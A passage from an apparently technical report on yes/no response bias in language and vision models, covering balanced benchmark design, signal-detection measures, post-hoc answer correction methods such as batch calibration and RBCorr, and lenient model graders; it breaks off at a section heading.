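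It also matters what the two members share. *NaturalBench* uses groups of two questions and two images, with answers that alternate. The first question has the answer yes for the first image and no for the second, and the second question has the reverse. The researchers give credit for a question answered correctly on both images, for an image with both its questions answered correctly, or only for all four. Working through the possibilities gives:

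| Way of answering | Single answers | Question right on both images | Image with both questions right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Ignores the image, yes to one question and no to the other | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Ignores the question, yes to one image and no to the other | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

When a test asks two questions about one image, a model can still get both right without looking at the image. If the test instead asks one question about two images, a model can get both answers right without reading the question. MME's stricter score gives credit for an image only when the model answers both questions about it correctly. *Mask What Matters* (2026) reports that researchers add this score to ordinary accuracy, for a total out of 200. If the two questions have opposite answers, a model that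 always gives the same answer scores 50, and one that guesses at random averages 75.

*NaturalBench* (2024) was hard for every image model tested. People scored above 90%, and GPT-4o trailed them by more than 50 points under the strictest scoring. GPT-3.5, given the questions without the images, still scored at chance after training on half the test, which is good evidence that the design had removed most of the clues in the text.

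### Comparisons asked both ways round

Testers can balance a text-only comparison question by also asking it in reverse. If two rivers differ in length, "Is the first longer than the second?" and "Is the second longer than the first?" have opposite answers, so a model that says yes to both has contradicted itself. The tester doesn't need to know which river is longer. The flip pairs used for moral opinions work on the same principle. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) asked such reversed comparisons separately and found that models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with plausible-sounding reasoning each time.

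Swapping the two names reverses a question more cleanly than adding "not", which can change what is being asked. But the swap still can't distinguish a model's preference for a word from a tendency to accept whatever claim the question contains.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses comparisons that need no outside knowledge. Its prompts describe a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The correct answer is yes for half the questions. With "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 got 93.1% right without written reasoning. With "left" and "right" in the same problems, it got only 70.9% right and said yes to 78% of the questions. If nearly every reply was a yes or a no, its hit rate in the left-right version works out to about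 99% and its false alarm rate to about 57%.

The model's lean toward "yes" evidently depended on the vocabulary. It also depended on how the premises were phrased, since restating some of them from the other person's side raised accuracy with "left" and "right" to 83.8%. The lean didn't raise the score because the correct answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no", but the model would still answer "yes" to more than half of the wrong seating plans if someone used it to check them.

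Jiang and Zhai also require both members of a pair to be right, but their pairs are two descriptions of the same line-up with the same correct answer. This tests whether a model's answer stays the same when the description is reworded, but it doesn't catch a default, because a model that always says yes gets both members right in half the pairs, twice as often as random guessing would. Jiang and Zhai do adjust one of their consistency measures for how often the model says yes. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got both descriptions right 56.8% of the time and exactly one right 32.7% of the time. The newer GPT-5.4 got nearly everything right on lines up to that length when it could reason at medium or high effort, so these failures mostly concern quick answers.

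### Choosing what is absent from the picture

Image models can describe objects that aren't in the image, which researchers call object hallucination. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for it called POPE. The test has six questions for each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, all in the form "Is there a … in the image?"

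The yes-items come straight from the annotations. The no-items are about objects missing from the picture, which Li and colleagues chose in three ways. For the random version, they picked absent objects at random. For the popular version, they picked the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection. For the adversarial version, they picked the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse.

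MultiModal-GPT, one of the first models tested, answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions and scored exactly 50% on both. Its false alarm rate was already 100%, so harder no-items couldn't lower its score. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, had a hit rate of about 94% in all three versions, but its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.4% and then 74.4% as the no-items got harder. This means its false alarm rate rose from about 16% to 31% and then 45%.

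A lean towards "yes" therefore costs little when the absent objects are implausible and a lot when they are plausible. This changes rankings as well as scores. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, tested 17 later models, and two of them almost traded places:

| Model | Hit rate | False alarms, random | False alarms, adversarial | F1 rank, random | F1 rank, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
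| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 95.9% | 7.1% | 33.7% | 3rd | 17th |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 15th | 5th |

Both versions had the same yes-items and the same number of no-items. Splitting a test evenly between the two doesn't determine how much it penalizes each kind of error, because that also depends on how likely the no-items are to draw a wrong "yes".

Neuhaus and Hein then checked the labels and found more errors among the items marked yes. Of these, 9.3% did not show the object (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley labelled as broccoli) and 13.8% were debatable. Only 1.7% of the items marked no were wrong, and 4.3% were debatable. Models inclined to say yes were therefore marked right for reporting objects that weren't there, while stricter models lost points for correctly rejecting them. With corrected labels, PaliGemma2-3B's hit rate rose to 90.1%, and it moved from 14th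 to 4th place on the average of the three versions. InternVL2.5-26B fell from 1st to 10th.

The correction, which removed debatable items and fixed the rest, also left the labels unbalanced. About 43% of them are now "yes", so a model that always answers "no" scores 57%.

### Where image models stand

By 2025 many models answered more than 90% of POPE's items correctly, partly because its pictures and 80 kinds of object had become too easy. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a web-scale collection of images for pictures in which models wrongly reported an object that was absent. They kept 1,341 pictures on which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL made this mistake, had people confirm that the object was absent, and added a similar number that did contain it. Three open models not used in the search correctly answered "no" for 96% of the absent objects on POPE but only 49% on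 the new test.

PaliGemma2-3B, one of the three models, looks cautious on POPE, where it gives very few false alarms, but on the new pictures it said yes to 59% of the absent objects. The researchers had chosen these pictures to fool models, so the 59% figure doesn't estimate the model's error rate on ordinary photographs. Still, the result shows that a low false alarm rate on one set of questions whose correct answer is "no" is weak evidence that a model is generally reluctant to say yes.

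In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) tested eight small open models on 670 questions about whether two things in a picture have the same colour or material. Five models leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". When they changed "same" in the question to "different", the answers to the two versions contradicted each other on 31.4% of the questions, averaged over the models.

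Three quarters of the pairs really were different, and this affects which model looks best:

| Model | Right on "same" pairs | Right on "different" pairs | Accuracy as tested | Accuracy with equal halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.6% | 97.0% | 79.1% | 61.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.2% | 51.8% | 57.9% | 64.0% |

Qwen had the highest accuracy of the eight models and the strongest lean. The lean raised its accuracy on this test, but with equal halves the lean would lower its accuracy, and Qwen would score below InternVL. Qwen may well be better than InternVL at telling the pairs apart, though, because its d′, counting "same" as the yes answer, is about 1.2, against 0.8 for InternVL.

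When the models answered wrongly, they could usually still supply the information needed for the right answer. Wu and Latecki also asked for the colour or material of each object separately and compared the two replies themselves, which gave the right answer for 66.3% of the questions that the models had got wrong. Enlarging the two objects and showing them side by side raised accuracy by only about one point. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these figures don't describe the strongest commercial systems.

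POPE is still in use. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it alongside a new set of 9,000 questions, which ask about one present object and three absent ones for each image. A model that always answers "no" would score 75% on the new set.

### Which sentence is grammatical?

Replacing a yes/no question with a choice between two statements removes the words "yes" and "no". A dispute about grammar was over whether this makes a test fairer or changes what it tests.

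Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic Testing of Three Language Models*, asked models whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models tended to answer "yes" and accepted many ungrammatical sentences, which the researchers took as a sign of poor knowledge of language. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language Models Align with Human Judgments on Key Grammatical Constructions*. They used minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences instead of asking it a question, and the models mostly gave the grammatical one a higher probability.

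The same model can score 50% on a pair of sentences when asked whether each is acceptable, and 100% when the test compares the probabilities it assigns to them. Suppose only the first sentence is acceptable. If the model rates it somewhat higher than the second, but both ratings are above its threshold for answering "yes", it answers "yes" to both and gets one right. It also assigns the first sentence a higher probability, so it gets the comparison right.

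The two scores aren't on the same scale, though. Under the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, a model that compares two items and picks the one with more evidence is right with probability

Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, since the variation in both items adds up. For models A and B, with their d′ of 1.53, this gives 86%. Their yes/no accuracy on equal halves was 75%, and even with a perfectly placed criterion it would be only 78%. Most of the gain from 75% to 86% therefore comes from having two items to compare, and a higher score on minimal pairs doesn't by itself prove that a lean was hiding much knowledge.

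The formats also measure different things. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair shows whether a model's predictions follow the rules of grammar. A yes/no question shows whether the model can apply the idea of a grammatical sentence to one example and report the result. Its answer depends on how readily it says "yes" and how it understands "grammatically correct". Minimal pairs are better evidence for a claim that a model has not learned a rule. Someone choosing a model to proofread essays should care more about the yes/no result, because an essay doesn't come with a corrected copy to compare against.

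### Clues that survive balancing

Asking a model to choose between statements can reintroduce the guessing that balanced pairs prevent. One statement may sound more likely than the other, or match something in the model's training data. On TruthfulQA and other tests, models can often pick the right option without the question.

*Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. InternLM-2.5-7B picked the right ending for 74.9% of the items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with four options per item, compared with 89.2% when it saw the whole item. Qwen2-72B got 48.8% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Scores fell close to chance on subjects where all the options look alike, such as numbers or "true" and "false". Bare "yes" and "no" options also reveal little about which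 answer is right, so the equivalent check for yes/no questions is to remove the picture or passage and keep the question, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Cao and colleagues attribute most of the effect to models having seen the test items in training. Shuffling the options made almost no difference. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions cut Qwen's MMLU score to 35.3%, as you would expect if the model had memorised the original set. But the replacement would also remove any clue in how the options relate to each other, such as one being the odd one out. They got better evidence by training a small Llama model on items from 15 subjects. Its score without the questions roughly doubled on those subjects, to 63%, and hardly changed on 15 others. This shows that memorisation can produce the effect, but not how much of the effect it explains in models whose training data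 is unknown.

### Equal halves and real questions

People mostly ask about clock towers that are there, so a model that leans towards "yes" on such questions is using true information about its users. Removing that information can lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained their best system on balanced scenes, it answered 72.8% of the original, naturally unbalanced questions correctly, compared with 79.2% when they trained it on unbalanced questions.

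Whether those six points matter depends on the purpose. A blind person asking a phone what is in the room wants the answer most likely to be right, so the system can fairly use the habits of people who ask such questions as evidence. A researcher who wants to know whether the system can see should ignore those habits, and a test with equal numbers of yes-items and no-items suits that purpose. If the test's makers also publish the accuracy on each type separately, others can weight the two by the mix of questions they expect, provided that their no-items are about as likely to draw a wrong "yes" as those in the test.

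## Correcting the answers afterwards

Even on a balanced test, a model that leans towards "yes" or "no" gets some items wrong because of the lean. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can apply *answer correction*, which means estimating the lean, subtracting it from every item's score and using the corrected scores to determine the answers again. Most papers call this calibration, a term already used for how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right.

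### Two meanings of calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) compares a language model to a weighing scale that needs zeroing. A footnote distinguishes this sense of "calibration" from the older, statistical one, which this report calls *probability calibration*. Probability calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct.

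The usual check for probability calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups answers by confidence and plots the accuracy of each group. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. But this diagram can miss a lean completely. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them yes-items, and is 86% confident every time:

| Answer | Times given | Times right | Accuracy | Confidence |
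|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 400 | 380 | 95% | 86% |
| "No" | 600 | 480 | 80% | 86% |
| Both | 1,000 | 860 | 86% | 86% |

Overall the model is perfectly calibrated, although its "yes" answers are underconfident and its "no" answers overconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) gives formulas that split calibration error into underconfidence and overconfidence. For this model, each comes to 3.6 percentage points (40% of 9 and 60% of 6), so the two cancel when the answers are pooled.

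The simplest remedy is to draw one curve for the "yes" answers and another for the "no" answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an alternative, which plots P(yes) on the horizontal axis and the share of items whose correct answer is "yes" on the vertical axis. The "no" answers then fall in the left half and the "yes" answers in the right. The example has two points, 20% at 0.14 and 95% at 0.86, and both are above the diagonal, which means that the model gives "yes" too low a probability. In the ordinary diagram, a curve above the diagonal means underconfidence, so the axis labels matter. It also helps to draw separate curves for each kind of question, since *TypedBench* (2026) found that the direction of the error changed between questions put to the same model.

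Fixing the probabilities and fixing the answers are separate jobs. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a calibration curve as a straight line in log-odds. For a yes/no question, that amounts to

true log-odds of yes = a + b × model's log-odds of yes.

Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate probabilities, changes only b. It can't change any answer, because log-odds of zero stay at zero. An answer correction changes only a. In the example, a is about 0.78 and b about 1.19, which corrects both probabilities without changing any answer. The answers should stay the same, because 80% of the items the model rejected were no-items.

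### Asking about nothing

Without a correction, the model's answer is yes if L = ln[p(Yes)/p(No)] is above zero. Guo and Yuan (2026) point out in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that the corrections below replace zero with another reference point. The corrections differ mainly in where they get that reference point.

Zhao and colleagues got theirs from a question with no content. They were studying GPT-3 with a few worked examples in the prompt, and found that reordering four examples could move its accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. Much of the damage was a simple shift towards one answer. With one prompt, GPT-3 would have scored 94% if it had needed a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.50 to call a review positive. Their procedure estimates such a shift without any labelled items:

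1. Keep the instructions and worked examples, but put "N/A" where the test item would go.
2. Record the probability of each answer, do the same with "[MASK]" and with nothing at all, and average the three.
3. Divide the probabilities for each real item by these averages, and take the larger result.

Dividing the probabilities is the same as subtracting the log-odds. Suppose P(yes) is 0.30 for the empty prompt and 0.45 for a test item, which are −0.85 and −0.20 in log-odds. The corrected log-odds are −0.20 + 0.85 = +0.65, a probability of about 0.66, so the answer changes from no to yes. The correction effectively lowers the threshold for "yes" from 0.50 to 0.30.

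The method assumes that an unbiased model would be undecided about "N/A". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found a case where this looks wrong. In the QNLI test, a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so a model may reasonably lean towards saying that one answers the other. The correction then treats this lean as a bias and removes it from every item. With the correction, the QNLI score of Google's PaLM 2-S dropped from 81.2% to 56.9%.

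### Using the test's own words

An empty prompt also can't reveal a bias toward one answer that comes from the subject of the test. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked the small model GPT-J whether random English words were hateful or neutral, and it showed no preference. When the random words came from a collection of tweets for testing hate-speech detection, the probability it assigned to "hate" rose to 0.95, although the two labels were nearly equally common in that collection.

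Their correction therefore joins random words from the unlabelled test items into a string as long as an average item, and records the probability of each answer. It averages these probabilities over 20 such strings and divides by the result, as before. On three sets of tweets, with eight worked examples, GPT-J's average F1 was 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with the empty prompt and 64.2 with random words from the tweets. With no worked examples, the empty prompt lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9, while the tweet words raised it to 65.9.

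Zhou and colleagues dropped artificial inputs altogether. They average the model's scores for each answer over a batch of real test items and subtract the averages. This needs no extra calls to the model and no labels, and about ten items were enough for a good estimate. These are some of their accuracies with one worked example per label:

| Model and test | No correction | Empty prompt | Random test words | Batch average |
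|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-S, average of 13 tests | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, average of 13 tests | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Some of the 13 tests have three possible answers, so the averages aren't purely about yes and no.

### Competing words and labelled items

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) started from a different problem. Several words can express the same answer, so they compete for probability. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.30 and "Correct" 0.20. Comparing only "Yes" with "No" gives "No", although "Yes" and "Correct" add up to 0.50. It is hard to list every word that might count and add up their probabilities, so the 2021 method instead divides each answer's probability by its probability after a bare prompt without the question. If the bare prompt gives "No" 0.40 and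 "Yes" 0.20, the ratios are 1.0 for "No" and 1.5 for "Yes", and the answer becomes "Yes". For two fixed answer words, this is nearly the same calculation as the empty-prompt correction.

With labelled items, a tester doesn't have to guess what an unbiased model would do. The tester sorts the items by L, tries each possible threshold, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. This estimates the best threshold for data with the same mix of "yes" and "no" labels. The model has to be scored on different items, because the threshold will partly fit chance features of the items used to choose it.

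Zhou and colleagues also tried a compromise, using labelled items to set how much of the batch average to subtract. It raised PaLM 2-S's score from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only from 74.3% to 75.3% on average over the 13 tests.

(Changing the model itself is another option. Yu and colleagues retrained attention heads, and *Beyond Performance* (2024) compared corrections with light training on 16 labelled items.)

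### Models that always gave the same answer

Guo and Yuan's October 2026 study tested five open models newer than PaLM 2, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The test is harsh because it concentrates on cases where the model's answer had almost stopped depending on the item. Three of the models were diffusion models, which write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. Each model saw worked examples and then labelled texts using one of 20 pairs of words. When the labels were "yes" and "no" and the model saw eight examples, four labelled "yes" and four labelled "no", Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 answered "yes" every time, while the diffusion models did so 46% to 57% of the time.

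Guo and Yuan applied the corrections to 86 combinations of model and word pair. In 45 of these, the model had given at least 80% of the items the same label and scored close to chance. They counted a case as repaired if neither label still had that large a share:

| Reference point | Repaired, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 16 |
| Random words from the test | 16 |
| The same item without worked examples | 4 |
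| Batch average | 45 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because subtracting the average always leaves some items above zero and some below. This makes a fairly even split almost automatic, whether or not the model can tell the items apart. Accuracy is the better measure, and it recovered in 36 of the 45. In the other nine, there was no information about the items left to recover.

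The third row shows Guo and Yuan's version of the method from Holtzman and colleagues, and it is probably a poor indication of how well the original works. If a model can already partly distinguish yes-items from no-items without worked examples, subtracting its score for the same item without those examples removes some of that information along with the lean toward "yes" or "no".

The study also helps explain when an empty prompt works. For the 38 most lopsided cases, Guo and Yuan divided the size of the lean on the empty prompt by that of the average log-odds on real items. When the ratio was below 0.55, the correction worked in none of the 18 cases. When it was 0.8 or more, the correction worked in four cases out of five. The empty prompt usually leaned the right way but not far enough, because part of the lean appeared only when there was a real item to label.

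### Sixteen models and two sets of questions

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) did the most direct work on yes/no questions. They tested 16 open models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo) on two balanced sets of questions. COMPS asks about properties of things, such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. EWoK describes a situation before asking about it, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" Bhatt and Ivanova measured bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions, so −1 means a model always answered "no" and +1 means it always answered "yes".

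Models from the same family leaned the same way on a given dataset and prompt, but changing the dataset or the prompt could reverse the direction. When the prompt contained no instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS, but three of them leaned towards "no" on EWoK. Chat-tuned models were less biased than their untuned versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average.

Their generic correction is an extreme form of the empty prompt. It feeds the model only the token that marks the start of a text and subtracts the resulting log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Their specific correction splits the questions into five parts. To correct one part, it averages the log-probabilities over the other four and subtracts those averages. (The paper's text has the sign of this step reversed, which would double the lean, but Bhatt and Ivanova's poster describes it correctly.)

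| Questions and prompt | Bias, generic | Accuracy, generic | Bias, specific | Accuracy, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS, question only | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| EWoK, question only | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| COMPS, with examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| EWoK, with examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

These are relative changes in the averages over the 16 models. A change of −100% in bias would remove the average lean, and −208% means the lean reversed and became slightly larger than before. A 7.2% gain would raise a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%. Opposite leans could cancel out in these averages, but the specific correction also brought the leans of individual models close to zero.

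The generic correction did badly because what a model would write at the start of a text has little to do with how it answers questions on a particular subject, such as iguanas. The specific correction did well because it used similar questions, but it can still make a correct answer wrong. The poster's example is "Sally pays salary to Harry. Is Sally Harry's boss?", to which one model correctly answered yes, with log-odds of 0.50. If that model's average on such questions were 0.80, the correction would change this answer to no.

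### RBCorr

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) reduced the number of questions needed for the correction. They drew 100 items in which each answer was correct equally often, averaged the log-probability of each option, and subtracted these averages from the options' log-probabilities on the remaining items. Drawing more items added little. They tested 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, on four yes/no sets and on multiple-choice and entailment questions. With two worked examples in the prompt, all the models leaned moderately towards "no" on the yes/no sets. Larger models and chat-tuned models usually leaned less.

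The detailed results are for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Bias here is the distance between the share of "yes" answers and one half:

| Version and questions | Accuracy before | Empty prompt | Batch average | RBCorr | Bias before | Bias after RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 0.203 | 0.009 |
| Untuned, reading | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.009 |
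| Untuned, COMPS | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.185 | 0.011 |
| Untuned, EWoK | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Chat, arithmetic | 78.8% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 0.159 | 0.008 |
| Chat, reading | 86.6% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Chat, COMPS | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Chat, EWoK | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 0.122 | 0.018 |

In the second row, a bias of 0.410 means that the untuned model gave the same answer to 91% of the reading questions. When half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", such a model can get at most 59% right, and this one got 59.0%. It was correct almost every time it departed from its default answer. Its probabilities ranked the items well, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

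The corrections also change how the two versions compare. On raw scores, chat tuning seems to improve reading by 27.6 points. With RBCorr the gap is 0.8 points, and the untuned version scores slightly higher on arithmetic and COMPS. Most of the apparent improvement in reading came from a change in how readily the model said "yes".

RBCorr did only a little better than the batch average on most of these sets, and on COMPS the batch average did better for the untuned model. This is expected, because the sets are balanced, so an ordinary batch from one of them is nearly balanced too.

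Bhatt and Ivanova then checked whether a correction from one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy:

| Correction borrowed from | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another set of questions | 200 of 912 (21.9%) | +1.3 points |
| Another model in the same family | 105 of 1,008 (10.4%) | −0.1 points |
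| Another prompt | 65 of 624 (10.4%) | 0.0 points |

The 80% rule is strict, and these counts include the multiple-choice and entailment questions. But the averages aren't encouraging either, and corrections borrowed from another model or prompt increased the bias on average. A tester therefore needs to estimate the bias separately for each combination of model, prompt and question set.

### When most answers really are "yes"

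Batch averaging assumes that an unbiased model's scores would average out to the midpoint, which is only true if about half the items are yes-items. For example, a model with a d′ of 1.53 and no lean has an accuracy of 78% on a test with 80% yes-items. Because most items are yes-items, the average evidence in the batch is above the midpoint, and subtracting it raises the criterion to 0.46, which creates a lean towards "no". The model's share of "yes" answers falls from 67% to 52%, and its accuracy falls to 67%. With the best criterion for this test, its accuracy would have been 85%.

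RBCorr avoids this by requiring equal numbers of yes-items and no-items in the set it averages, so someone has to label those items. It would leave the unbiased model at 78%. If the tester knows that 80% of the real questions have the answer yes, adding ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the corrected log-odds would bring the model closer to 85%, provided that the log-odds are well calibrated.

Zhou and colleagues' results only partly support this worry. With PaLM 2-L, batch averaging lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC, where the answer is yes for about two thirds of the pairs, and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP, a similar test where it is yes for a bit over a third. But accuracy barely changed on BoolQ (90.0% before and 90.1% after), where about 62% of the answers are yes. A small shift changes few answers when a model's log-odds are far from zero on nearly every item, which may be why accuracy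 didn't fall on BoolQ.

### Hidden probabilities and long reasoning

All these methods need the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which many commercial models don't provide. A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Bhatt and Ivanova suggest, though they expect this to be less precise. If 30 of 100 replies are "yes", the log-odds are about −0.85. If none are, the probability of "yes" could be 1% or one in a million, so the tester can't tell how large a correction would change the answer.

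Asking a model for its confidence works for some models and fails for others. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the probabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 stated were close to its actual accuracy, while those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were barely related to its accuracy. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on users' devices and whose interface hides its probabilities. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so no shift could make it informative.

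Written reasoning causes a different problem. Once a model has written "so the clause is valid", the probability of the "yes" that follows mostly reflects that sentence. Suppose the final answer always has a probability of 0.999, which gives log-odds of 6.9 for "yes" and −6.9 for "no", and 60% of the answers are "yes". The batch average is then about 1.4, and subtracting it changes no answers. Any lean toward "yes" or "no" had its effect earlier, while the model was reasoning. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) found something similar in small models, which were consistently overconfident on reasoning questions, with most of their probabilities near the top of the range.

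Letting the model reason from the start several times and counting how often it ends with "yes" would give a better estimate. But this multiplies the computation needed and brings back the problem of answers that never vary. For current models that reason at length, asking balanced questions and reporting the hit rate and the false alarm rate is usually more practical than attempting a correction.

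### The deployed model and the repaired one

The untuned Llama 3.1 8B is 59% accurate on reading questions before correction and 88% accurate after it. Bhatt and Ivanova argue that corrected scores are closer to a model's true capabilities. The 88% does show that the model's probabilities contain the information needed to answer most of the questions. But someone who types in a question and reads the reply gets the uncorrected answer. The higher score is for the model combined with a correction by subtraction that uses 100 labelled questions.

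A developer who sorts documents with a small open model can easily build that system, and the corrected score is the relevant one as long as the incoming documents resemble the labelled ones. The uncorrected score matters to someone buying a finished chatbot. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned some fact or skill usually gets better evidence from the corrected score, since a low uncorrected score may only reflect a badly placed threshold.

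Test makers should therefore report both the raw and corrected scores, with the hit rate and false alarm rate before and after correction. They should also say where the reference point came from, how many labelled items it used, and whether those items had the same mix of answers as the test. When they compare several models, they should correct all of them in the same way. Otherwise they will compare the raw score of a model with hidden probabilities to the scores of open models with adjusted thresholds.

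## Conclusions about graders, forecasters and models' reports on themselves

People also use yes/no answers to measure things other than test performance. A model may mark another model's work as right or wrong, forecast whether an event will happen, or report whether it notices something about its own state. In each case, a tendency to favour one answer can change the conclusion people draw.

### Graders that accept nearly everything

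Researchers often have a language model mark free-text answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as graders. Each model wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then labelled all the models' comments as valid or invalid. People had labelled the comments from six of the models, so the researchers could check the graders' labels on those comments.

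Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hides this bias toward accepting comments, because only about 7.5% of them were invalid. A grader that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, and one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). Its d′ is about 1.07, almost the same as the 1.08 of a grader that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Gemini seems to have had a stricter threshold for accepting comments, without being much better at telling good ones from bad. Its labels are still more useful as they stand, with a Youden's J of 0.37 compared with 0.21 for the other grader.

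A low J also shrinks the gap between two models' pass rates, which is why Collot and colleagues choose graders by J. People judged 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid and 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's, a gap of almost nine points. The grader that passes 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would pass 93.2% of GPT-4's comments and 95.0% of Claude Opus 3's, a gap of less than two points.

Voting has limited benefit because the graders share a tendency to accept invalid comments. A majority vote of the 14 graders rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have caught them.

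### Newer graders and the direction of their errors

Leniency is common among model graders but not universal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the checkers that supply rewards in training. One model grader passed 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and failed 16.2% of correct ones. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, passed 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of correct ones. Ordinary programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form.

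Graders do much better when they can see the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to 600 difficult questions, with the reference answers provided. The graders averaged 96.5% accuracy across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Reducing the reasoning effort made no difference.

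The direction of their few errors varied with the model and the prompt. On 124 items where at least 90% but not all of the combinations agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance and every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of all errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

A grader with a 3.5% error rate misjudges 21 of the 600 items. If it wrongly accepts all 21, the score is 3.5 points too high, and if it wrongly rejects all 21, the score is 3.5 points too low. Two equally accurate graders could therefore differ by seven points on the same replies.

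The 96.5% is probably somewhat too high, because the graders' own verdicts partly determined which verdicts counted as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the combinations agreed on it, and decided only the other 47 items by hand. A mistake that nearly all the graders shared would therefore count as a correct verdict.

The share of a grader's errors that are wrong acceptances also depends on how many of the answers it grades are wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors by its three best small graders were wrong acceptances, and attributes this to a bias towards accepting. But if 60% of the answers were wrong, an unbiased grader that misjudged 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones would also have wrong acceptances as 60% of its errors. To compare graders, one needs to know how many wrong answers each one graded.

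### Working back from the pass rate
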